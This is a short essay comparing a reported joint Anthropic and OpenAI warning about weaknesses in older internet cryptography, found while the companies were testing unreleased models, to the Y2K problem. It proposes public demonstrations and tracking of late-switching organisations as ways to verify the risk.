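The warning that most resembles Y2K came on 5 December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own deadlines for switching to those standards to the first half of 2027.

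As with two-digit years, the fault is in software worldwide and a repair exists, but organisations again have to find every old program that needs it. If they all switch in time, nothing will happen, and by 2030 someone will probably question the expense.

Two important differences are that criminals and spies can look for the same weakness, and that they can record encrypted messages now and read them later. A failure might therefore stay hidden for years, as the Sheffield screening error did for months, so a lack of reports would be poor evidence that nobody had exploited the weakness.

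The companies could prevent most of the later argument by acting now. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record, but it relied on a private briefing. Independent cryptographers could encrypt test messages with the old algorithms and ask the companies to read them in front of witnesses. The companies could also deposit their methods with a panel, which would publish them once most organisations had switched. Anyone could then repeat the attack on an old system, just as engineers could run an unrepaired program past midnight.

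Such a demonstration would prove that the fault exists, but not how much harm criminals would have done with it. To estimate that harm, investigators should follow the organisations that switch late. They would need to start before the deadline by listing the organisations that still use the old algorithms and getting them to agree to report break-ins, because a hospital or bank that avoids a break-in has no reason to tell anyone it switched late.
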